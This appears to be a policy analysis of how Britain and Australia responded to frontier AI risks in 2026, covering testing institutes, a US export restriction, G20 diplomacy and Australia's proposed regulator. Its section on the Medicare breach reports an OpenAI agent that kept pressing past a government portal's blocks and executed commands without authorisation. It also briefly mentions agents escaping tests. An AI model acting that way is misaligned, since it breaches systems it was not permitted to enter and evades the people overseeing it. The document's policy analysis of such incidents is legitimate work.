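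Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access to models. The institute could help set standards for the AI that the state buys for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that check compliance. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and it could become the industry's standard tool. Attaching standards to state purchases would let Britain impose some conditions without a regulator. But it would not affect companies that don't want the contracts, and it would do little about risks during training.

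The mismatch between warnings about AI and the law is now clearest in Britain. AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported, and the Prime Minister spoke of a dangerous tipping point. Yet the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still has no law governing the safety of frontier AI, nearly two years after ministers promised to consult on one.

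A right to test models and demand information is easier to justify than a power to halt them. It would place little burden on developers, and even people who think the danger is small should want to know if they are wrong. To justify a power to halt models, one must either think the danger is greater or believe that officials should have the power ready before they need it. The Tony Blair Institute's concern about trust applies to both, but Parliament could set a legal minimum for access and let AISI keep negotiating for more.

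## What a country can do when the leading models are built abroad

Most of the best models come from companies based in the United States or China, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Parliament could require any developer that sells in Britain to hand over its models for testing, but British law has little power over how foreign companies train them. Canada, Australia and nearly all the other countries with a national AI strategy are in much the same position.

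Britain's economic gain from AI depends on access to foreign models, so another government can take some of it away. The danger also comes from foreign models, which ministers can keep out of British offices but can't stop people using elsewhere. If a terrorist abroad used a model banned in Britain to start a pandemic, people in Britain would still catch the disease.

### The restriction of June 2026

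In a March 2026 Commons debate, one speaker warned that the United States could put British companies on its entity list and immediately cut them off from cloud services, software and AI tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026). The list names organisations that American firms generally need a licence to supply.

Three months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department took a much broader step and barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had given officials a preview before the release and worked with them to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no way to limit Fable to Americans, so it turned both models off for everyone.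 American export controls had mostly concerned chips and other hardware, and HSF Kramer notes that officials had never used them to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

Officials relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June they allowed a list of trusted partners, including major American companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). They lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide. Customers had gone without it for about 19 days.

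The economic damage outside America was probably small. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), so few firms could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout.

Losing every foreign model would be far worse. If AI eventually added £400 billion a year to the British economy, 19 days without it would cost about £21 billion, and more if firms had forgotten how to work without it. The June order shows that the United States can cut off its allies and will sometimes do so at very short notice. It is much weaker evidence that the United States would cut off an ally's whole economy.

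### How British and Australian bodies used the episode

The House of Commons science committee was already worried about dependence on foreign technology. In a report on digital government, it had called Britain's reliance on a few large providers an "unacceptable point of weakness" for public infrastructure, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026).

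The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its next report, *Science diplomacy* (2026), on 7 July, a week after the controls ended. Two days later its chair, Chi Onwurah, told MPs that the American decision had proved "there is actually a kill switch" (Beyond the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026).

The committee asked the government to define what technological sovereignty means for critical technologies, particularly AI, and to identify the supply chains Britain depends on most. Ministers would then use that analysis to decide what to invest in and what to buy. They would also explain how far they planned to rely on domestic capability, trusted partners and wider groups of allies.

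Ministers had refused, on national security grounds, to list the capabilities they wanted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*, the committee replied that secrecy was unlikely to hide much from Russia or China but was "leaving UK tech companies in the dark". The committee's point is fair, because a start-up can't plan to supply something the government won't say it needs.

The committee also criticised the idea of "sovereignty as leverage", which Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* describes as having a sovereign capability without owning all the technology behind it. A country might, for instance, be so good at testing models that others would hesitate to cut it off. The committee's doubts are supported by what happened in September, when AISI lost access to a new Anthropic model for 17 days despite Britain's expertise in testing.

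Ministers could use the last Conservative government's "own-collaborate-access" framework to decide which technologies Britain should own, which it should develop with partners and which it should buy. The Labour government had not mentioned the framework in any publication, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*. Onwurah thought it was useful but too general to guide decisions. On 8 July the technology secretary told Onwurah's committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power. That aim is clearer, but it covers most of the expensive parts of AI.

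The committee launched its inquiry more than a year before the restriction and focused it on health, quantum technology and space. Its report is therefore a better guide to how ministers should set priorities than to whether Britain should pay for a frontier model.

The Australian Academy of Science used the restriction to argue for spending on research. After the government announced an Office of AI and new AI standards in July, the Academy's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests, we must invest* responded that coordination was not enough. It said Australians had lost access because the United States had restricted the models to its own nationals. The order was meant to do that, but Americans lost access too.

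The Academy wants better computing facilities, a larger skilled workforce and specialised Australian models for fighting bushfires, improving health and protecting the Great Barrier Reef. These may well be worth having, but a bushfire model can't write software or answer a customer's email, so it wouldn't replace Fable if the United States cut Australia off again.

### Three responses and the problems they address

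A country in this position can build its own capability, set conditions for selling AI in its market, or seek an agreement with other governments. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each option would help with four problems.

| Problem | Sovereign capability | Conditions on the home market | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another state cuts off access | Helps most | No help | Helps if that state keeps its word |
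| A foreign company sells an unsafe closed model | Little help | Helps most | Helps |
| A foreign company publishes a dangerous open-weight model | Little help | Little help | Helps if the company's government takes part |
| A foreign developer loses control of a model during training | No help | Little help | Helps most, if inspectors can enter the laboratory |

Sovereign capability is mainly insurance against losing access to foreign models. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost the country £100 billion, and a domestic fallback would avoid half the loss. The fallback is then worth up to £500 million a year, or £50 million if the chance is only 0.1%. Either sum would pay for something useful, but probably not for a company that could keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

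A fallback model only has to be good enough for the task, such as summarising patients' notes when a hospital loses its usual model. The journalist Tom Ough has argued that Britain could narrow the gap with the United States and China by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Open-weight models make good fallbacks because nobody can withdraw a file already on a British computer. But many are Chinese, so the government would need to check them for hidden flaws and couldn't count on getting the next version.

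A country also has to keep the companies it helps to create. Onwurah told MPs that Britain should particularly regret that DeepMind became the base of Google's AI work instead of staying British-owned. She recommended specialist investment funds and more government contracts for young companies. A successful British developer would at least come under British law, but that would not make its American and Chinese competitors more careful.

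### Conditions on access to the home market

A government has some influence over foreign developers that want to sell to customers in its country. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a paper on the Oxford Martin School's website, argues that well-designed domestic laws can shape what companies do abroad. One way is a "London Effect", in which a company that must meet a British standard finds it simplest to meet the same standard everywhere. Other governments may also copy a good law.

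The London Effect should be strongest where a rule leads to a change in the model itself. If British testers found an easy way around a model's safeguards, the developer would probably fix the model for all its customers worldwide. The effect should be weakest where the company can treat Britain as an exception. The American order affected everybody because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A company can much more easily sort users by the country they are in, using their internet and billing addresses, so a developer that disliked a British rule could withdraw from Britain alone.

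How much Britain can demand of a foreign developer depends on how much its market is worth to that developer. Suppose a developer earns £1 billion a year from British customers. It would almost certainly pay £20 million for a compulsory test. But it would probably leave the British market rather than pause its training worldwide for six months, because it might lose its position in a much larger market. Conditions on market access therefore work well for getting tests and incident reports but poorly for controlling what happens in a foreign laboratory.

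A foreign government can also interfere, as Washington did in September, and the company may then have to give up the British launch even if it would have been willing to take the test.

### Why open-weight models weaken these conditions

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents. A regulator can tell the developer to stop serving British customers, and the developer has sales to lose if it refuses.

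The regulator has much less power over an open-weight model. Someone in Leeds can download the files from a foreign website and run them on their own computer. The developer may have no British office, customers or income, so a ban would not hurt it.

The regulator could still stop British banks from using the model and British data centres from hosting it. Those measures would prevent many accidents, because most firms obey the law. But they would do very little to stop misuse by criminals, which is one of the main reasons to worry about dangerous models.

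Strict rules for closed models could also encourage firms to switch to open-weight ones. A government could limit this by applying the same tests to any model that a business uses in important services, however the business obtained it. But British businesses would then bear the cost instead of the foreign developer, and people who put growth first most want to avoid that kind of burden.

Open-weight models are good insurance against a cut-off because they can't be recalled once published, but this also makes them hard to regulate. A government therefore can't fully have both security of supply and the power to recall a model. It could reasonably accept open-weight models of modest ability as a fallback and seek international limits on publishing the most dangerous ones.

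### The Manchester Compact

Britain began seeking an international agreement in September 2026, when Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. He presented Britain as an honest broker in a divided world, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied at home. He also announced an AI partnership with the United States, which could make China slower to accept Britain as neutral.

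Burnham wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in the city on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street set out four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
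- AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could check compliance with the second and third fairly easily, because a developer either reports an incident or doesn't. The first is harder to promise because AISI has doubts about current safety techniques. The fourth is mostly an aspiration. None of the four specifies what a government should do when a developer fails the checks.

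AISI is due to publish proposed standards before December's G20 meeting in Miami, where Burnham will take over the group's presidency from President Trump. A Greek account of Politico's reporting, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, suggests he will probably avoid any bold move there and start private talks instead.

The comparison with 2008 is encouraging in some ways, but nearly every G20 member then had its own banks to regulate and had already been hurt by the crisis. Most frontier AI developers are in just two members, the United States and China. If those two refused to sign the compact, it would cover very little frontier training even if every other member signed. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, likewise thinks that Britain can lead but needs the support of both countries.

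American support looks doubtful. Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails in September, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His government also stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, where the other members adopted a declaration calling for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* treats that declaration as a sign that others will go ahead without the United States. They can do so on digital services for poorer countries, but they need American permission to inspect an American laboratory.

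The G20's earlier work on AI gives mixed evidence. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) describes an analysis of 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of competition or rivalry in their passages on AI. He takes this as a sign that cooperation can survive when relations between states are bad. But companies and governments competed hard throughout those years, and the G20's 2019 AI principles were not binding. Agreeing on friendly wording is also much easier than agreeing to let foreign experts examine a valuable model.

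One official told Politico that Britain might need something like the "coalition of the willing" that supports Ukraine. Politico pointed out that this coalition had spent nearly two years on security arrangements that still weren't in place. Even so, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate. If Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and others required the same test, a developer would have to take it only once and would lose far more customers by refusing. An agreement among buyers could therefore strengthen each country's conditions on market access even if the United States and China stayed out.

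### Whether domestic law should wait

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for a bill. Less than two weeks earlier, the business committee had said that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

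The committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months (by mid-February 2027), with negotiating priorities, milestones and the names of the ministers responsible. The objectives would cover access to models, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Ministers would also assess options for a treaty, and the committee has begun collecting evidence on a global convention.

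There is a reasonable case for waiting for an international standard. Complying with one standard would cost developers less than complying with several national ones, and British firms wouldn't bear a cost that their competitors avoided. Britain might also keep more of the goodwill it needs from the US government for access to models.

But if ministers waited until after the Manchester summit to introduce a bill, the regulator wouldn't start work until around the end of 2029, assuming Parliament took a year to pass the bill and the regulator took another year to open. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until the summit to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. He said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers add some requirements sooner, but admitted that it doesn't cover the wider problems of AI.

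The committee has the better argument on incident reporting and access for testers. Both already appear among Burnham's guardrails, and Parliament could let ministers adjust the details to match whatever the G20 agrees. Britain would also find it easier to ask other countries for rules it had already adopted. The case for waiting is stronger for a power to halt training, which would have little effect on foreign developers unless their governments cooperated.

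### Whether a middle-sized country can reduce a global risk

One objection to caution is that a middle-sized country bears the economic cost of its own restrictions while American and Chinese developers set the pace. In the earlier illustration, an AI-assisted pandemic has a 1% chance of happening and would cost Britain £1.38 trillion. If the people who might start one are spread around the world in proportion to population, fewer than one in a hundred live in Britain. A perfect ban on the dangerous model in Britain alone would then be worth only about £115 million, because attackers elsewhere could still use it. If the ban cost British firms even 1% of the £38 billion that AI might add in its first year, or £380 million, it would do more harm than good.

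Making the same model safe for every user in the world would be worth £13.8 billion to Britain, or 120 times as much. AISI can sometimes achieve part of this, because developers have changed their models after its tests. More than 99% of the people these changes protect live in other countries, and their governments may be happy to let Britain pay. But AISI's budget is small enough to be worth paying even if ministers count only British lives. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which would let them check developers' claims without building their own institutes.

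An institute in London can't slow down a laboratory in San Francisco, and developers can ignore the institute's findings. Its main use against loss of control during training is to give the American and Chinese governments evidence that might persuade them to act.

National rules work much better when most of the harm would happen at home. If British hospitals used an AI agent to prescribe drugs and it began making dangerous mistakes, nearly all the victims would be in Britain, and a regulator could order the hospitals to stop using it even if its developer was based abroad.

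## How Australia went from no new AI law to a safety regulator

In April 2026 the Australian government told Parliament that its new AI safety institute would not be a regulator. On 10 November it promised to create a separate regulator and impose binding duties on companies that build frontier AI. The two decisions came seven months apart, a short enough period to check what ministers learned in that time and what they already knew.

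### The mandatory guardrails of 2024

In 2024 the government published a proposals paper on ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Option 3 in the paper was a new economy-wide AI Act that would have made the guardrails binding. A Senate committee on adopting AI endorsed that option in November 2024. The endorsement is the first of the 13 recommendations listed in ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. The Act would probably have covered an employer who used AI to rank job applicants, since the committee wanted "high-risk" to include AI that affects people's rights at work.

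The committee also wanted to classify general-purpose models as high-risk, so that their developers would face stricter testing and transparency requirements. According to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*, the committee's reasons included concerns other than catastrophic risk, such as the developers' secrecy and market power, their use of copyrighted and personal material, and the way they had avoided its questions.

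In Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3*, the committee quoted a McKinsey estimate that put the total economic value of automation, including AI, at between A$1.1 trillion and A$4 trillion by the early 2030s. Senators could not use this estimate to determine how much a law might reduce growth, because the range was so wide and included other kinds of automation.

McGrath and Reynolds, senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, disagreed with the main recommendation. Their *Dissenting report* called an AI Act a "last resort", to be used only for gaps that ministers couldn't fill by amending existing laws. They thought an Act would inevitably reduce productivity when productivity growth was already close to zero. To show what red tape might put at risk, they cited a gain of up to A$115 billion a year, which matches the fastest scenario in the study by Microsoft and the Tech Council.

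But the two senators described AI as an unprecedented threat to cyber security and privacy, and called the government's inaction "a disgrace". They pointed out that the industry department had admitted in January 2024 that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms from AI. So the committee's majority and the Coalition both wanted the government to act, and disagreed mainly about how many businesses a new law should cover.

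### The National AI Plan

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission gave the Labor government much the same advice as the Coalition had. It advised ministers to pause the guardrails until they had finished checking existing laws for gaps, and to use AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The same report contained its A$116 billion estimate of the gain from AI.

That month a group of campaigners and researchers published a gap analysis of their own, the AI Legislation Stress Test. It surveyed 64 experts about five threats from AI, and the vast majority found current laws inadequate for all five, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The experts' top priority was AI that gives people dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Without effective regulation, 42% expected such AI to kill more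 than 1,000 Australians a year or cost more than A$20 billion.

Those figures are judgements, and the lead author, Greg Sadler, campaigns for AI safety, so they are weak evidence of how likely the harm is. Sadler's argument about the gap in the law is stronger because it doesn't depend on the figures. The medicines regulator can deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but no regulator was responsible for a general model that could help someone make a virus. He said that leaving such risks to the businesses that use AI was like telling drivers to install their own airbags.

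The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, said it was about "making sure technology serves Australians", according to SBS News' *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence*. Its stated goals were to capture the opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe, but it dropped the ten guardrails. Ministers would rely on existing laws and spend A$29.9 million on an AI safety institute.

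Australia had promised an institute at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Ten months later it was the only signatory without one, as campaigners complained in EIN Presswire's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025). The new money was spread over four years at about A$7.5 million a year, well under a tenth of the budget of Britain's AISI. *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (Lundie, 2025) told businesses that the institute would work alongside existing regulators and give them more expertise for testing AI systems.

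This was a reasonable way to help an existing regulator do its job. But for the risks that worried Sadler, no regulator was responsible for acting if the institute warned ministers that a model was dangerous. The Australian Academy of Science had also supported the guardrails and an economy-wide AI Act in 2024. Ministers could answer that they would change the law once the institute showed them where it needed to change.

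The government kept to this position when it replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, writing that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI (Australian Government, 2026). It also reported the Home Affairs department's view that AI would almost certainly amplify existing threats to national security and could create new ones. The department was already coordinating a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology. The government therefore knew about at least some of the most serious risks when it decided it didn't need an AI regulator.

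### Binding rules for data centres

Three months later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new law, but mainly for other reasons. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, he promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI (Albanese, 2026). Large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies and any extra water infrastructure, and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. The law would also let artists and journalists control whether AI companies trained on their work, and at what price.

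Albanese thought Australia could set these terms because AI companies need land and electricity, and it has plenty of both. He regretted that the world had not limited social media a decade earlier and wanted to act sooner on AI. But he warned that trying to legislate for every possible risk could drive investment away altogether.

On the same day, he created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, its task is to design and legislate the standards and "unlock AI training in Australia". The office therefore has to both attract AI companies and write rules for them.

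The speech contained no safety duties for frontier developers. The press release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, also called *AI in Australia's interests*, listed safety among the requirements companies would have to meet, without explaining what that meant. On 20 July ministers set out their consumer safety priorities, including a duty of care for online services, stronger privacy law, and checks on automated decisions by federal agencies. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues called safety and innovation "complementary goals" and argued that safeguards build the trust people need to adopt AI. They did not propose a frontier regulator either.

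Some security experts thought this missed the main danger. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s AI complacency* dismissed the speech as "feelgood sentiments in place of credible policy" and said AI was already making the national cyber agency's job harder.

Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The committee was at work and the government was already preparing a law three weeks before anyone in the federal government heard about the Medicare breach.

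### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released in November, the agent got the server to carry out its instructions without a password. It then read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

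OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the site holds statistics on healthcare use, not individual medical histories or bank details. But the agent may also have affected three other government health websites. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" when the site repeatedly blocked it.

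The delay in telling the government was much worse than the direct damage:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for reporting security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
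| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI safety institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

If the law had required companies to report within three days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. A law would have to make developers watch their agents more closely to shorten that period. The reporting rule also would not have helped Services Australia, which didn't notice the break-in and took a day and a half to see the email.

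The breach is only modest evidence of catastrophic risk, for much the same reasons as the Hugging Face break-in a month later, and it was also a fairly minor intrusion. But it showed that a leading developer could fail to notice for weeks that its own agent had broken into a government computer.

The breach is also a weaker argument for a new law than it first seems. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against breaking into computers. His point is fair, though such laws fit badly when no person decided to break in.

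### The October letter and the November announcement

The joint committee sent the Prime Minister its early advice in a letter on 12 October. The committee called for independent safety audits of frontier developers, access to their systems for outside experts, and clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. It also asked the government to monitor the risk of people using AI to develop biological weapons.

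The Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and the Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, both signed the letter. Duniam's signature could be consistent with the Coalition's 2024 position that an AI Act should be a last resort, although it looks like a reversal. McGrath and Reynolds had allowed for a law that filled gaps nobody could fill by other means, and a law aimed only at frontier developers could meet that test.

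The government announced its regulator four weeks later. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have six duties, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes them:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
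- publish safety and security frameworks and follow them
- adapt as standards and rules change

The law firm found that each duty reflects a recommendation in the committee's letter. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, officials said the AI safety institute would carry out the independent assessments and the regulator would enforce the rules. British MPs proposed a similar division of labour eight days later. But the Australian announcement, as Piper Alderman describes it, includes no power to halt the training or release of a model. The regulator's main means of enforcement would be "significant penalties".

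Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach, including one to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. Mayger (2026) explains in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that a company could commit this offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This partly answers Chiodo, because prosecutors would not need to show that a person had intended the break-in.

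The guardrails Australia abandoned in 2025 were for high-risk uses of AI throughout the economy, whereas the new duties apply to the few companies that build the most advanced models. An employer who uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, would have no new duties. The Productivity Commission had objected mainly to economy-wide rules, so ministers could take much of its advice and still create a regulator.

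### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The joint committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, came out at the end of November with 46 recommendations. It explains how the safeguards might work in practice, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

The committee wants evaluators embedded in developers' laboratories, with "employee-like access" to the developers' systems and activities. Ordinary testers usually receive a nearly finished model for a limited time. An embedded evaluator could also see how the company trained the model, what its agents were doing internally, and whether staff were following the published safety framework. The Medicare agent was an internal system, so a test before public release might never have covered it, but an embedded evaluator would have had a chance to notice the problem.

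No company trains frontier models in Australia, so the committee suggests that developers abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. If Britain's AISI had already examined a model, for example, Australia could accept the findings, and its own small institute could focus on dangers that others had missed.

This is a sensible way for a middle-sized country to avoid wasting money, but it makes Australia depend on other countries' access to models. During the 17 days in September when AISI could not test a new Anthropic model, it would have had no findings to share. Legislators would also need to decide which foreign tests are good enough. A two-week test of a finished model is not equivalent to having a permanent evaluator in the laboratory, and a company would prefer the test.

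Australia's security agencies would prefer that companies train frontier AI models in Australia. Abigail Bradshaw, who runs the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry that her staff learned about escaping AI agents largely from the media and voluntary conversations. Officials say in Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* that hosting the companies would give the government "access and influence". The inquiry's committee agreed that agencies should get early access to models trained in Australia.

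Here the economic and safety cases support the same policy, since a new laboratory would bring investment and give officials a chance to inspect it. But a government that has worked hard to attract a laboratory may hesitate to fine it. The company could also threaten to train its next model elsewhere, where Australian officials would have no early access to it.

### Protecting companies that report

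A company that reports its own mistake gives the regulator evidence against itself. To make reporting less risky, the committee recommends extending what Australian law calls limited-use protection. Regulators could not use the information in a compulsory incident report to impose a penalty, but they could still investigate independently and punish the company for what they found.

In the Medicare case, the regulator could not have based a fine on OpenAI's email, but it could still have based one on records from the government's own server. However, Services Australia had not noticed the breach and probably would not have checked those records without the email. The law would need to specify whether such evidence counts as independent. If it does, companies get little protection, but if it doesn't, a company could protect itself from almost any penalty by reporting first.

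A workable compromise would protect prompt and complete reports but allow penalties for late ones. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to report in August instead of September. This protection would matter most for near misses inside a laboratory, because the government has no server of its own to examine there.

### What is still only a proposal

Most of this is not yet law:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
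|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Operating and testing frontier models, without enforcement powers |
| Office of AI | Operating since July |
| Regulator, penalties and the six duties | Announced, with legislation expected in 2027 |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Government has agreed to consider it |
| Limited-use protection | Recommended by the committee, while ministers have agreed to explore something similar |
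| Embedded evaluators and recognition of foreign tests | Recommended by the committee |
| Licences for large data centres | Recommended by the committee |

The announcement also leaves much of the regulator's job undefined. Ministers have not said which companies count as frontier developers, what a serious risk is, what "rapidly" means or how large the penalties will be. If "incident" covered only break-ins at Australian organisations, for example, companies would not have to report an agent that escaped from a test in California.

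Other parts of the final report have met objections. In a dissent, Senator David Pocock argued that AI companies should seek permission before using copyrighted work and that copyright law should not change for three years. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Australian Academy of Science welcomed the support for public computing but complained that the committee had not explained how to pay for it. The Academy proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud providers and data centre operators.

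The regulator has better prospects than the guardrails did, because the committee's leaders from both major parties support its main duties. But the guardrails were also a detailed government proposal before ministers dropped them.

### What moved the government

New economic evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. The Productivity Commission's estimate was more than a year old by November, and ministers were as keen on investment as they had been in July. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a growing backlash against AI companies and their data centres, and quoted Albanese as saying that "social licence is absolutely critical" for AI. His argument that growth depends on trust may have made a regulator more attractive, but ministers had used the same argument in April, when they decided against one.

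New evidence of catastrophic risk is a somewhat better explanation. Models became more capable during 2026, and agents from several companies got into systems they were not supposed to enter. The government has also withheld the full rapid review, apparently for national security reasons, so ministers may have seen worrying evidence that the public has not. But experts had warned ministers about biological weapons and cyber-attacks before the National AI Plan, and the government had not responded by creating a regulator. Albanese admitted in November that the direct implications of the breach were "minor", though he thought a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious.

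The Medicare breach fits the timing best. Ministers had proposed no frontier safety duties in July, and they announced a regulator 47 days after telling the public about the breach. OpenAI also took 83 days to tell the government about the break-in, which contradicted the National AI Plan's premise that existing laws and regulators could keep Australians safe. That delay was harder for the government to dispute than a forecast that AI might kill 1,000 people a year.

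The breach was probably only one reason Australia moved to a safety regulator. Ministers were already drafting a law and had said it would cover safety, and the joint committee might have recommended similar duties anyway. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the breach in the same week that AI companies warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of their own technology. Without the breach, Australia might well have adopted some safety rules, but probably later and with less emphasis on reporting incidents.

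Reacting to a minor breach is sensible if the breach exposes a weakness that could later cause a disaster. But it can also lead a government to concentrate on the kind of failure it has just seen. Australia's proposed duties are best suited to dealing with agents that break into computers and companies that are slow to report the break-ins. They would do less about a developer that publishes an open-weight model that could help someone make a virus. Under the plans announced so far, the regulator could fine the developer afterwards but could not stop the release.
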